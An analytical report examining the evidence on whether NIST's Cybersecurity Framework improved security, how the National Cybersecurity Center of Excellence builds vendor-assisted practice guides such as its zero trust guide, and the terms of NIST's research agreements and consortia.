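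The 146 utilities are not representative of the sector, which has tens of thousands of water systems. They had asked for an assessment, so they probably had a manager who already cared about security and had time for it. A village waterworks with three employees might not have known that assessments were available.

Besides the framework, the utilities had an assessor who looked at their systems, helped them plan and came back twice. That help might have improved their practices with any sensible checklist. EPA had no comparison group of similar utilities without the assessments, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. For instance, news of attacks on infrastructure gave every utility a reason to pay attention to security during those years.

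GAO gives 146 as both the number of utilities that had adopted the framework and the number that had completed all three assessments, so EPA seems to have counted a utility as an adopter if it finished the programme. If utilities that made little progress were more likely to drop out, the average improvement among those that stayed would be too high. The results are still evidence that a willing utility can improve with outside help, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a utility simply downloads the framework.

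The Department of Defense reported a larger gain. Contractors that went through its cyber resilience analysis more than once improved the associated practices by an average of 42%, according to GAO. These companies also chose to be assessed again, and many had contracts that required better security.

Energy companies were less positive. Of 57 people who answered the Department of Energy's questions about using the framework, 12 reported improvements in basic security practices, 11 in managing risk and seven in responding to incidents. At least 27 reported none of these improvements. The department thought it needed more information, and by June 2026 it had not given GAO any documents to support its later claims of progress.

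For the federal government, GAO accepted examples instead of a measurement. In one example, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had published a separate Cyber Threat Framework. This does not show that any agency protected its systems better, though publishing the framework may have been useful.

### Whether attacks did less damage

An ideal study would follow similar organisations with and without the framework and compare their losses from attacks. The available evidence is much less direct. *Cybersecurity and the NIST Framework*, a review of research published between 2015 and 2024, found that many organisations recognised the framework but adopted it unevenly, and that the empirical evidence had key gaps.

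The Department of Homeland Security came a little closer by measuring weaknesses. It scans the networks of organisations that sign up, looking for software flaws that attackers are known to use. GAO reports that the average number of these flaws fell between April 2022 and June 2023. The department linked the decline to a set of security goals that it had matched to the framework. But these organisations had all signed up for a service that finds such flaws, which alone may explain why they fixed more.

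Insurance premiums are another indirect measure, because insurers lose money if they misjudge risk. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Higher NIST CSF and HCIP Coverage Linked with Lower Cyber Insurance Premium*, a study of 58 American health organisations in late 2023 found that premiums rose by 6% a year for those that used the framework as their main guide and by 18% for the others. The American Hospital Association (2024), one of the study's partners, reported that almost six in ten used the framework this way, so the study compared roughly 34 organisations with 24.

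The study found only a correlation, though the HIPAA Journal presents the gap as a reward for lower risk. Hospitals with bigger security budgets may be more likely both to choose the framework and to get good terms. An insurer may also charge less because an applicant can fill in the forms properly, and premiums don't directly measure how much a hospital lost. One of the organisations behind the study was Censinet, which sells risk assessments to the health industry. The 2025 edition, which used self-reported data from 69 organisations, again found smaller premium increases among framework users, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3rd-party risk, asset management continue to be cybersecurity weak points for healthcare*.

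The strongest study of cause and effect comes from Israel. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a mandatory official survey that asked companies which of 20 security measures they had and whether they had dealt with a cyberattack in the past 12 months. Companies with more measures reported more attacks, probably because companies buy security after an attack and attractive targets buy more of it.

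To avoid this problem, the researchers needed a reason why some companies had more protection before the attacks. The Israel National Cyber Directorate had published a guide to cyber defence in June 2017. All 993 companies in the sample knew of the guide, and 384 said they had implemented it fully. Those companies had an average of 15.8 measures, against 14.7 for the rest. The researchers used this difference in implementation as what economists call an instrumental variable, to estimate how extra protection affected the chance of an attack, while allowing for size, industry and internet use.

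They focused on six basic measures:

- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor authentication
- tools that detect malicious software
- software that the manufacturer still supports
- encryption

The companies most at risk were large firms with high revenues that sold online and used cloud services. Having all six reduced their estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

The Israeli guide adopted version 1.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework, according to NIST's *Success Story* on the directorate. The study therefore compares companies that fully implemented a national adaptation of the framework with companies that knew of it but did not. In the raw figures, 42% of the first group had an incident, compared with 49% of the second.

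The estimate is uncertain, however. Its p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the published standard error gives a 95% range from a fall of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about five. The method also assumes that implementing the guide affected attacks only through the measures in the survey. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign that a company was vigilant, and a vigilant company may also train its staff better or set up the same tools more carefully. If so, the estimate would combine the effects of that training and care with those of the six measures.

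The survey's definition of an "incident" also included attempted attacks that security staff had to deal with. Only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm, too few for the researchers to study losses. The findings support the view that basic protections prevent some incidents, but they do not establish that the American framework, which requires none of the six protections, reduced damage.

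Having a protection may not be enough either. Marsh, an insurance broker, analysed thousands of organisations and found that they now differed mainly in how well they deployed and maintained basic controls, rather than in whether they had them, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). A Profile can record that a company has a monitoring system without recording whether anyone reads the alerts.

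### How a voluntary framework gained force

In the 2014 review, an information technology company told NIST that people still feared regulators or Congress would make the framework mandatory. Another respondent wanted regulators to promise not to punish companies for weaknesses the companies found while using it in good faith. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of December 2014 wrote NIST's role into law and partly addressed these concerns by keeping the framework voluntary and limiting regulators' use of what companies told NIST.

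The framework became mandatory for federal agencies in May 2017, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13800. The order told each agency head to use the framework and to report within 90 days on how the agency would do so. A year later, most of the agencies still had poor ratings. An order could not supply missing staff or replace old systems in a year. It did make agencies report, so GAO could count government as one of the few sectors with measured adoption.

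Several states encouraged companies to use security frameworks by offering them protection in lawsuits. Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence against certain claims if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include NIST's and the ISO/IEC 27000 family. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, and Connecticut's law of the same year protects such companies from punitive damages. None of these states requires a company to use the NIST framework. But a company that wants the protection must be able to show a court that it followed the framework it chose, which is harder than reporting in a survey that it did.

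Financial companies tried to adapt the framework to rules they already had to obey. An industry council wrote a version that matched the five functions to those rules, and the council asked regulators to recognise it. Treasury officials told GAO that financial companies concentrated on what regulators required and were unlikely to implement the framework unless regulators demanded it. In 2014, by contrast, companies had told NIST they worried that regulation would spoil the framework.

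In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays, and the shutdown caused fuel shortages. The Department of Homeland Security then ordered critical pipeline operators to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, test their existing practices and take specific protective measures. In December it issued orders for freight and passenger railways as well. The framework had been available for seven years by then, and the government evidently no longer thought voluntary guidance was enough for pipeline operators.

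The department also published a shorter list of voluntary security goals in October 2022. It matched each goal to a practice in the framework and intended the list for businesses of every size. Small organisations had been asking NIST for something like this since the framework was being drafted.

By 2021 NIST had translations of the framework in languages including Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, and GAO reported that many foreign governments had adopted it. Israel went further than most American regulators. In 2021 it issued a second edition of its own guide, based on version 1.1 of the framework, and required government offices to use it. Israel's cyber directorate also asked regulators to adopt the guide for their industries and planned a national certification scheme, which NIST has never offered. Israeli officials told NIST that regulators and lawyers were easier to persuade because organisations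 around the world had already tested the American framework.

### Can a company claim to use it and change nothing?

A company can truthfully say it uses the framework while doing only part of what it recommends, because each company sets its own target and judges itself. The water utilities that EPA counted as adopters were doing only half of the recommended activities on average. Several commenters who responded to NIST in 2022 warned that the framework's lack of detail could lead organisations to interpret it inconsistently. One said that organisations invented their own ways of scoring themselves, and another said that smaller organisations needed more prescriptive steps.

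NIST ruled out running its own certification programme, although certification is the obvious remedy. At the Tampa workshop, its officials asked companies to think first about how much confidence they needed that someone was managing a risk, and then about how to prove conformity. A certified company may also be less secure than its certificate suggests. A 2022 study by Toftegaard, cited by Gandal and colleagues, found that ISO/IEC 27001 certification had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators.

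Supporters of the framework reply that critics are judging it by the wrong aim. They wanted it to provide a common language in which a security engineer, a chief executive and a supplier could discuss the same risk. Users praised this in 2014 and again in 2022, when one commenter described using the framework across about 900 operating companies with different businesses. A binding checklist could not have suited all of them and would have gone out of date sooner.

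This is a fair description of what users valued, but people who answer NIST's requests are likely to be those who benefited from the framework. The 2013 executive order was meant to reduce cyber risk to critical infrastructure, and a common language is only a means to that.

The better argument for the framework is that other bodies built on it. EPA turned it into an assessment, the Department of Homeland Security into a list of goals, and Israel into a guide that government offices had to follow. They did not have to negotiate the basic categories with industry again, but each added something NIST had left out, such as an assessor, a short list of priorities or an obligation. Most of the evidence that practices changed comes from programmes like these, so the framework deserves some credit for the changes, though it is impossible to say how much.

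### Versions 1.1 and 2.0

NIST began the first revision in December 2015 with a request for information. It received 105 responses, fewer than half as many as it had analysed in 2013. According to NIST's *Analysis of Cybersecurity Framework RFI Responses* (2016), respondents disagreed about whether the framework needed an update. If NIST did revise it, they wanted public drafts, workshops and as little disruption as possible.

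They also wanted NIST to stay in charge of the framework for the time being. Some feared that a new owner would listen less to industry or start charging for the text, which helps explain why NIST never carried out its plan to hand the framework over.

Version 1.1 came out on 16 April 2018, with 108 subcategories, up from 98. It added a category on supply-chain risk, one of the subjects NIST had set aside in 2014, and a section on self-assessment. One respondent had proposed a line under which organisations would protect logins with more than one factor, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. NIST instead added a line calling for authentication in proportion to the risk, and included a single factor among the acceptable examples. A company that judged the risk to be low could therefore meet it with a password alone.

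The second revision started in February 2022. NIST's *Initial Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information (RFI)* (2022) covers more than 130 responses, which contained over 4,000 recommendations. Most commenters wanted the framework to stay flexible and voluntary, but more than 500 passages were requests for more guidance on how to apply it.

Commenters still disagreed about measurement. Some wanted NIST to expand the Tiers, and others wanted it to remove them. Several asked for specific metrics, while others thought these would destroy the flexibility that made the framework useful. One reported that members of its organisation wondered whether anyone could find out which sets of controls led to fewer incidents.

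After more workshops and public drafts, NIST published version 2.0 on 26 February 2024. Both revisions took at least two years, twice as long as the original. NIST wrote the new version for organisations of every kind, not only critical infrastructure. It added examples of how to achieve each outcome and short guides for particular readers, including small businesses.

The largest change to the Core was a sixth function, Govern, which covers who is responsible for cyber risk, what policies they set and how they oversee suppliers. A respondent to the first revision had suggested a governance function eight years earlier. NIST kept the Tiers as an optional tool and still let organisations assess themselves.

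## How a project runs at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence

The Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes and leaves each organisation to work out how to achieve them. NIST offers more practical help through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) in Rockville, Maryland, where NIST staff and security vendors connect commercial products in a laboratory until they work together. NIST then publishes a practice guide that documents the system in enough detail for others to copy it. Companies contribute more to these projects than they did to the framework's workshops, supplying products and engineers, sometimes for years.

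### Who runs the centre and who pays

NIST founded the centre on 21 February 2012, with the state of Maryland and Montgomery County as co-sponsors. In its announcement, NIST gave a figure only for the federal share, $10 million from that year's budget. Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland senator who had helped secure the money, expected the centre to keep the state ahead in cybersecurity jobs, which helps explain why a state and a county wanted to sponsor a federal laboratory. In 2014 state, county and federal officials signed a further agreement on operating the centre, according to Montgomery County's *County Enhances Role as Cybersecurity Leader* (2014). The three partners renewed the arrangement for five years in March 2023.

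In October 2012 NIST also began looking for long-term corporate partners. Under the terms in the Federal Register's *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE)* (2012), a US company would join for three years, work on site and contribute equipment that every project could use. In return it would get priority for a place in each project, but only for equipment it already had at the centre and components compatible with it. Eleven companies had signed up by April 2013, according to NIST (2013), and an undated NCCoE fact sheet gives the number as 22. Partners can still send guest researchers, and they help to identify new projects, according to NCCoE's *Collaborate with Us*. A vendor can therefore influence which problem NIST works on before NIST asks anyone for products.

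The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit organisation, has helped run the centre since September 2014 through a federally funded research and development centre. This type of institution works for the government under a long contract and must be free of conflicts of interest and of bias towards any company or product. NIST needed that neutrality because competing vendors would bring their products into the same laboratory. Under the contract, federal staff kept overall management of the centre, and MITRE took on engineering and technical support, daily operations and facilities.

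The contract allows NIST to spend up to $5 billion over 25 years, but spending has been far lower. HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery Contract DOCSB134114CQ0010*, a page of federal contract data, shows $233 million committed by March 2025, or about $22 million a year. At least $24 million of that was for running and maintaining facilities. MITRE has since announced a renewal to 2029.

The federal government pays for NIST's staff, MITRE's staff and much of the upkeep, and readers get the guides free. Vendors contribute products and engineers' time through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which the federal laboratory pays them nothing.

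### Choosing a problem

NCCoE (2026), in a draft portfolio of its projects, gives four tests for choosing a problem:

- It affects the whole country.
- NIST has relevant standards and expertise.
- Commercial technology can address it.
- Companies keep raising it.

In January 2026, NCCoE was forming a project on keeping track of industrial equipment. This problem, which the invented water utility had with its pump controllers, passes all four tests. Even a serious problem would fail the third test if nobody yet sold a solution to it.

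The portfolio listed 22 active projects, including two that were still forming and six that were ending. Only eight had collaborators under CRADAs. The others included exploratory studies and profiles that adapt the Cybersecurity Framework to an industry, for which the centre relies on informal help. None of the five AI projects listed a formal collaborator.

NCCoE also reports more than 180 formal collaborators. The portfolio's appendix has about 160 entries for the eight projects, and Google appears five times. So the 180 figure is probably a count of agreements, and the number of separate organisations must be smaller.

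### Finding the vendors

The centre's zero trust project, which ended in June 2025, went through every stage of this process. Zero trust is a way of designing a network so that no user or device gets access merely because of where it is or because it passed an earlier check. Older designs put a firewall around an office network and let anyone who got inside move about freely. NIST explains that this made sense when an organisation kept its computers in one building. It works badly when employees log in from home and the software runs in someone else's data centre.

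In November 2019, NCCoE and the Federal CIO Council, which represents federal agencies' technology chiefs, held a meeting where vendors and users compared their experience of zero trust. NIST then drafted a project description, and NCCoE took public comments on it until 14 April 2020 (NCCoE 2020). According to NCCoE's *How We Work*, staff then resolve the comments and publish a final description with a draft design. Vendors and users can therefore influence the requirements before NIST decides who will take part.

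On 21 October 2020, NIST invited vendors to apply through a notice in the Federal Register (2020). It listed the capabilities it wanted, such as managing identities, protecting data and monitoring devices, without naming any products. Vendors replied with letters of interest that identified what they could supply and which security requirements their products would help meet. The products had to be commercially available, and the letters could not contain trade secrets.

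NIST accepted complete letters in each category in the order they arrived, until the category had enough participants. Long-term partners had no priority in this project. Each vendor had to give the other teams access to its product's interfaces and to the experts who could connect them, and had to train NIST staff to operate the product. NIST provided the laboratory, offices, computing equipment and support staff, but did not promise to use every product.

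NCCoE reported an "overwhelming response" and announced 18 vendors, including Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon Web Services. Six more joined later, making 24.

### Building the example systems

The teams built 19 example systems and tested them on simulated company networks. One network had several cloud platforms, a branch office and a mock coffee shop with public wifi. Suppose an employee in the coffee shop wants to open a payroll file. The employee and the file are invented, but the parts that handle the request are those NIST listed in its notice:

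1. The request reaches a policy enforcement point, which controls the connection between the employee's laptop and the file.
2. A policy engine decides whether to allow it. It can consider who the employee is, whether the laptop's software is up to date, where and when the request was made, and how the laptop has behaved before.
3. If the answer is yes, a policy administrator sets up the session and issues the credential that the laptop needs.
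4. Other tools keep checking the laptop. If one of them detects malicious software, the policy engine can withdraw permission and the enforcement point ends the connection.

The permission covers only this file and this session. Someone who stole or broke into the laptop could not use that permission to reach the customer database. In an older network, they might have been able to move from the file to the database without another check.

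These parts are hard to combine because they come from different companies. The tool that detects malicious software has to send a warning in a form the policy engine can use, and the engine has to send its decision to the enforcement point. The vendors' staff helped install and configure the products and dealt with problems when they did not work together. The 19 examples use different combinations of products and several approaches to zero trust.

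NIST says the teams spent four years installing, configuring and troubleshooting the systems and working on the text. The final guide came out more than four and a half years after the call for vendors and more than five and a half years after the 2019 meeting. By comparison, NIST had drafted the Cybersecurity Framework in one year, and AI companies replace their leading models several times in four years.

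NIST (2023) issued a second preliminary draft of the guide's volume that links zero trust to existing security standards. The centre later released a draft of the guide for comment, announced in NCCoE's *Requesting Public Comment*, and published the final version in June 2025.

The products changed owners in the meantime. After the teams installed software from a division of VMware, Broadcom bought VMware and sold the division, which became a separate company called Omnissa. A reader who wants to copy that example must first find out who sells the software now.

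### What a reader can copy

The final guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), gives technical details of each example. Practice guides in this series provide component lists, configuration files and other information a reader needs to build something similar. This one also contains test results, lessons from connecting the products, and tables that match the systems' functions to the Cybersecurity Framework and the controls in SP 800-53.

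An engineer whose employer already owns some of these products could look for an example that uses them, copy the relevant settings and run the same tests. A manager could use the tables to show an auditor which recommended controls the new system would cover. The examples and tables are much more specific than the framework's one-line outcomes.

Few organisations will be able to copy a whole system. Alper Kerman, a NIST computer scientist who co-wrote the guide, said that "every ZTA [zero trust architecture] is a custom build". He described the examples as demonstrations and a starting point. Readers still have to assess their own risks, price each product and connect it to older systems that the laboratory did not have. A small organisation without a security engineer would probably have to pay someone to do this.

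### Whether willing vendors skew the designs

The centre can only build with products that vendors offer it. NIST checks that a product fits the project but does not run a competition to find the best one, so a good product may be missing because its maker applied late or could not spare engineers for several years. Sparing engineers is harder for small companies, though the zero trust group included some specialist firms as well as very large ones.

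Vendors also did much of the writing. Of the guide's 96 named authors, 79 worked for the participating vendors, ten for MITRE, five for NIST and two for consulting firms. For the 2023 volume, NIST thanked five reviewers, four of whom worked for vendors in the project. Vendor engineers know their own products best, so it is reasonable for them to write the descriptions. But they have little reason to say that a competitor's product is easier to install, or that a customer could manage without theirs.

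NIST has several answers to the charge of bias. It published its own general account of zero trust, SP 800-207, before it invited vendors, and their products had to fit it. It described the capabilities it wanted by function and opened the project to any company that could supply them. The project included 24 vendors and 19 designs, so no single company's approach became the model. MITRE's engineers had no product to sell, and anyone could comment on the drafts.

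These precautions work fairly well against favouring one vendor over another, but less well against a bias towards buying products. An organisation might reduce its risk by deleting old accounts or switching off unused remote access, but no vendor earns anything by demonstrating that. NIST chose to study problems that commercial technology can address, so its examples will naturally contain a lot of it.

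Including users in the project can help. In January 2026 the centre's collaborators on secure remote access for water systems included Denver Water and WSSC Water, two utilities that the result would affect. Banks and state motor vehicle departments were working with the centre on digital driving licences. But the zero trust project had 24 technology vendors, and users had to contribute through meetings and comments.

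### What "no endorsement" achieves

NIST includes a disclaimer in the guide that naming a product does not mean NIST recommends it or that it is the best available. The disclaimer is accurate, since NIST accepted the products in order of application and never ranked them against the rest of the market. It also makes it easier for NIST to work with a company's competitors on the next project.

The disclaimer does not remove the commercial benefit of taking part. Nextgov's *NIST Needs Tech Providers Help Developing Zero-Trust Practice Guide* (2020) described the project as an opportunity for vendors to "demonstrate their wares". In its notice, NIST told vendors that they would benefit from knowing their products worked with those of other participants. A busy buyer who sees 24 companies in a government guide may well still treat them as a shortlist.

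NIST says it names products because it could not otherwise describe the work adequately. This is convincing, because readers could not copy a guide without knowing which products its configuration files were for. The publicity is also part of what vendors get in return for several years of unpaid work, so fewer might take part without it.

### Whether anyone deployed the guides

NCCoE reports that several federal agencies have adopted systems based on its zero trust demonstrations, but it does not name the agencies, say how many there are or describe what they built. This is weak evidence that the demonstrations were used, and it does not show that the agencies became more secure.

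Even a list of the guide's users would not show how much it influenced them. When the centre announced the first vendors, its acting director, Natalia Martin, said that zero trust had already become "a federal cybersecurity mandate", so agencies would have had to build something even without the guide. The guide may have saved them time or helped them avoid mistakes. A comparison with agencies that did not use it could test this, but NIST has not reported one.

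The centre's other figures, more than 250 publications and over 700 products demonstrated, measure its output. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed parts of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, including the centre, in *An Assessment of Selected Divisions* (2025). The panel concluded that the laboratory's measures of dissemination showed how far its work reached. Its key recommendations included that the laboratory also measure the impact of all its work.

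The National Academies panel acknowledged that NIST is limited in how it can survey the people who use its work. It suggested alternatives, such as counting the problems adopters report or measuring the share of companies that return for another project. The portfolio allows a rough version of the second measure. Ten of the 24 zero trust vendors, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Cisco, also collaborated on at least one of the eight projects listed in January 2026.

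That is a fair sign that large vendors find the work worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about the other 14, some of which may have had no product that suited the current projects. It also measures the value to companies that sell security products, while the centre exists to help the organisations that use those products.

Formal audits add little evidence on whether the centre's practice guides improve security. The Department of Commerce OIG's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* lists the inspector general's reports on NIST up to May 2024, and none has the centre in its title. A 2017 audit of how NIST closed its contract files and a 2022 audit of the department's working capital funds covered wider subjects and may have touched on the centre, but neither title suggests that the auditors examined the guides' effect on security.

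NIST's best answer is that it offers the guides as examples. Readers who take one configuration from a guide and change the rest have used it as Kerman intended, but a count of complete copies would not include them. This makes the lack of evidence understandable, but Congress and the vendors still cannot tell whether four years of work on zero trust helped more than a shorter guide would have.

### Fewer staff and different priorities

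NIST has lost more than 700 posts since the start of 2025, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The Information Technology Laboratory lost nearly a quarter of its staff, about 89 people, leaving 289. These laboratory-wide figures do not show how many people left the centre. Kevin Stine, the laboratory's director, said the constraints were forcing it to focus on fewer priorities, with emerging technologies and the administration's aims at the top.

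The centre may be less exposed than other parts of NIST because MITRE and the vendors do so much of the work. But federal staff choose and manage the projects, and they have to resist any vendor who wants a design to suit its own product. Hiring more contractors would not replace them in that role.

For fiscal year 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million, which it described as a decrease of about $628 million. Doubleday's *Lawmakers boost funding for NIST after proposed cuts* reported that Congress rejected many of the proposed cuts. NIST received more than $1.8 billion in total, but funding for its laboratory programmes still fell by $13 million, to $843.9 million. The administration's request for 2027 would reduce laboratory funding to $729.2 million, although NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists cybersecurity and AI among the areas it would protect.

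NIST is using the same contractor for some of its new work on AI. In December 2025 MITRE (2025) announced that it would operate two AI centres for NIST, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST is paying for the second centre under the contract it first signed to support NCCoE, through a one-year order worth up to $9.9 million, according to HigherGov's *Delivery Order 1333ND25FNB770170*.

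NCCoE has also begun work on how a company can identify AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and control what they may do. In January 2026 it planned to publish a concept paper and ask for comments before deciding on a laboratory project. By the autumn it had released a summary of comments on software and AI agents, according to NIST's news page. That autumn the centre also gave notice in the Federal Register of a change to its process, so later projects may not follow every step that the zero trust vendors went through.

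## The research agreement that companies sign

The cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that vendors sign to join an NCCoE project is seven pages long. A 1986 law sets some of its terms, and NIST chose the rest. NIST has used CRADAs for research on subjects including genome editing, food testing and concrete, and it later used one for its AI consortium.

### What the law allows

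Congress created CRADAs in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, after finding that federal laboratories' developments should be accessible to others (EPA 2018). Under the U.S. Code, a laboratory may contribute staff, services, buildings, equipment and intellectual property to a joint project, but it may not give money to a partner outside the federal government. A company may pay the laboratory, which may use the money to hire people beyond its agency's usual staffing limits.

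The law also sets normal terms for inventions and secrets. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), its template for working with a single partner, follows them closely. Suppose that a small company, invented here, wants NIST's help to improve a chemical sensor:

- The company can show NIST a confidential design. NIST may use it only for the project and may not pass it on without permission, unless the law requires disclosure.
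- If the company's engineer invents something, the company owns the invention, and the government gets a free licence to use it for its own purposes.
- If a NIST scientist invents something, the company has an option on a licence, which can be exclusive within the project's field. It has three months to take up the option once the government announces that it will file a full patent application, and then six months to negotiate.
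- Before either side publishes, the other has 30 days to check the text for secrets and unprotected inventions.

NIST can also keep results of the research confidential for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets had they come from the company. In 2021 Congress allowed protection for up to 30 years where a technology, such as nuclear technology, needs that long to reach the market.

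### Why NIST does not pay, buy or appoint a committee

Under a CRADA, NIST provides staff time and laboratory space, and participants pay their own expenses. A grant would require NIST to fund every participant. A procurement contract would make NIST a customer choosing a supplier, while the NCCoE needs many competing suppliers to work together.

The statute excludes procurement contracts from its definition of a CRADA. The *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, says agencies should not use a CRADA simply to acquire products or services. NIST can therefore borrow a company's firewall under a CRADA to build an example system, but it should not use the agreement to equip its own offices.

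NIST could also ask companies for advice through a federal advisory committee. Such committees exist to exchange policy ideas and make recommendations to the government (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, 2024). Many come under a 1972 law on openness, which requires the agency to announce their meetings in the Federal Register, let the public in, keep minutes and appoint a federal officer to manage them, according to an Environmental Protection Agency guide. These rules make sense for a panel that recommends policy, but they would burden engineers who spend four years getting products to work together.

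The eCFR lists groups that fall outside the 1972 law, including those whose members give individual advice or exchange facts. Older guidance reproduced by FindLaw also allows each representative to advise on behalf of their own organisation. A consortium that does research and lets each member speak for itself should therefore fall outside the law. But a CRADA does not exempt a group automatically, because under the EPA guide it matters whether the group will give collective advice. If 24 vendors jointly recommended a policy for NIST, they would be much closer to an advisory committee.

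NIST's *Collaborative Agreements* (2023) describes a simpler agreement for joint research, which needs only a short research plan but does not let the partner contribute funds or get an option on a licence. Another simple agreement, a non-disclosure agreement, lets a company give NIST confidential information. The NCCoE's consortium agreement is a CRADA, but it drops most of the protection for secrets and inventions that the sensor company would have had.

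### Identical terms and no secrets

NCCoE (2022) published an example of its consortium agreement in August 2022. It has blanks for the project's purpose and for each member's staff and products, but the terms are fixed. NIST intends to sign identical agreements with all members. Each company signs only with NIST, so a project with 24 vendors needs 24 contracts.

If NIST negotiated each contract separately, the project might have to wait for the slowest legal department, and vendors would wonder whether a competitor had got better terms. A template is also quicker for the government. NOAA, the federal ocean and weather agency, explains in its *CRADA Partnerships Frequently Asked Questions* that its standard agreement is relatively simple to approve because officials have already vetted it.

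The drawback is that a company with an unusual legal or commercial problem cannot get a clause of its own. NIST can also change the terms during a project. It offers every member the same amendment, and it may immediately end the agreement with any member that does not sign by the deadline. Members do not vote on the change.

NCCoE also has each company agree that the company and NIST will not disclose proprietary information to each other. The definition covers scientific, business and financial information that a company developed entirely at its own expense, unless it is already public or NIST got it some other way. Because of this clause, NIST does not have to track which company supplied each secret, keep it from competitors in the same laboratory or remove it from the practice guide. It can therefore publish a complete guide with much less risk of revealing anyone's secrets.

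This rules out projects that depend on secrets. A vendor that knows of an unfixed flaw in its own product probably could not tell NIST about it under the agreement, although the flaw might matter more to users than anything in the guide. The vendor and NIST would need a separate confidentiality agreement for that.

NIST chose to ban secrets, even though the statute protects trade secrets that a partner shares under a CRADA. By contrast, the CRADA for BOTTLE, a plastics research consortium, covers several laboratories and companies and defines a category of marked proprietary information. NIST gave up access to such information in return for simpler administration and a guide that anyone can read.

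### Inventions, effort and endorsement

At the NCCoE, inventions made during the project go into the public domain, and neither NIST nor the company may patent them. The statute requires a laboratory to offer its partners an option to license its inventions, so each company formally declines that option in the agreement. The public-domain rule stops a vendor from helping to write a public guide and then charging readers for a patent on the design. It also makes the agreement a poor choice for a company that would invest in research only if it could own the result.

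This generosity has two limits. A contractor working for NIST may keep title to its own inventions under a separate law, the Bayh-Dole Act. Companies also keep all their rights in the products they bring, so a reader can copy the design of an example system for free but still has to buy the software.

Members agree to make "reasonable efforts." Nobody can promise at the start that one company's policy engine will be able to process warnings from another company's monitoring tool, and few companies would sign a contract that made them liable if it couldn't. Members also agree to commit the resources needed to install their products and connect them to the others, but NIST would find it hard to prove a breach if a company sent too few engineers or missed a deadline. Neither side gives any warranty or can claim lost profits from the other.

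A product often comes with software licence terms that a user accepts by clicking a button, and these may restrict testing or the publication of results. The agreement overrides all such terms, so NIST does not have to reconcile the licences of two dozen vendors before it uses their products. However, NIST and the members promise not to take apart or reverse engineer equipment that members supply. NIST can therefore test whether a product works with others, but it cannot use the project to look inside the product for hidden weaknesses.

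Under the agreement, NIST neither endorses nor evaluates commercial products. This reassures vendors that they will not receive a poor rating, but it also prevents NIST from telling buyers which product was best, even if its engineers have an opinion. Vendors may advertise that they are collaborating with the centre, and NIST supplies approved wording that includes the disclaimer.

Finally, either side may leave on 30 days' written notice without giving a reason. This must make it much easier for a company to join a long project, since it can withdraw if its budget or strategy changes. For NIST, the clause is a risk. If the maker of the policy engine left a zero trust project in its third year, NIST would have a month to find a replacement, and engineers from the other companies might have to rebuild their connections. The departing company would get its equipment back at its own expense.

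### How consortia work in other fields

NIST has run CRADA consortia on pacemaker leads, mouse cell lines, contactless fingerprint scanners, and rubber roof seams. Most of these subjects involve a measurement that many organisations need but none has much reason to develop alone.

The Genome Editing Consortium, which NIST announced in January 2018, is an example. Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place, but the editing tool may also cut elsewhere. A company developing a treatment needs to find these unintended changes, but its laboratory test may miss some. NIST (2018) planned to make DNA samples containing known changes at known frequencies, mixed into ordinary human DNA. A laboratory could run its test on a sample and count how many of the known changes the test detected. Other working groups would agree on data formats and vocabulary, and NIST has since asked for public comments on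 draft terms.

Members originally paid at least $20,000 a year or contributed something of equal value. NIST (2024) raised the minimum to $25,000 from January 2026. It also extended the consortium, which had been due to end in December 2025, for as long as the research plan requires, because it wanted more time for the original work and for two new topics. One of these is how to tell whether a test for unintended changes is good enough, so the central measurement problem was evidently still unsolved after almost seven years.

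Food laboratories have a similar problem. If two of them test the same cereal for a contaminant and get different results, at least one is wrong, and neither will want to publicize the disagreement. For a consortium due to start work in August 2026, NIST (2026) planned at least one study a year in which members test the same materials and send their results to NIST. NIST gives each laboratory a code and publishes the combined results without names, so a laboratory can see how far its results are from the others' without its customers finding out.

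| Consortium | What members contribute | How they treat information | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity centre | Products and engineers' time | No proprietary information; NIST publishes the design and settings | Practice guides |
| Genome editing | $25,000 a year or the equivalent in kind | No proprietary information; members get tools before the public | Control samples, data formats, shared vocabulary |
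| Food testing | Testing, materials or expertise, with no fee in the notice | No proprietary information; members exchange results, which NIST publishes under codes | Comparisons between laboratories, reference materials, proposals for standard tests |

The food agreement shows that NIST can relax its rule on secrets a little. Members are not allowed to give NIST proprietary information, but NIST might learn something commercially sensitive by testing a product that a member supplies. In that case NIST promises not to disclose the data for five years without the member's permission. Members also have 30 days to check the combined results before publication.

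The codes conceal laboratories' identities only if enough similar laboratories take part. In a group of three, each member knows its own result and might easily guess whose the other two are.

Fees depend on the project. NIST (2023) asked members of a consortium on 3D-printed construction for at least $10,000 a year or the equivalent in kind. NIST charged nothing to join a consortium on rapid tests for microbes. A fee of $25,000 is small for a large drug company but could deter a small laboratory that has no spare staff or equipment to offer instead.

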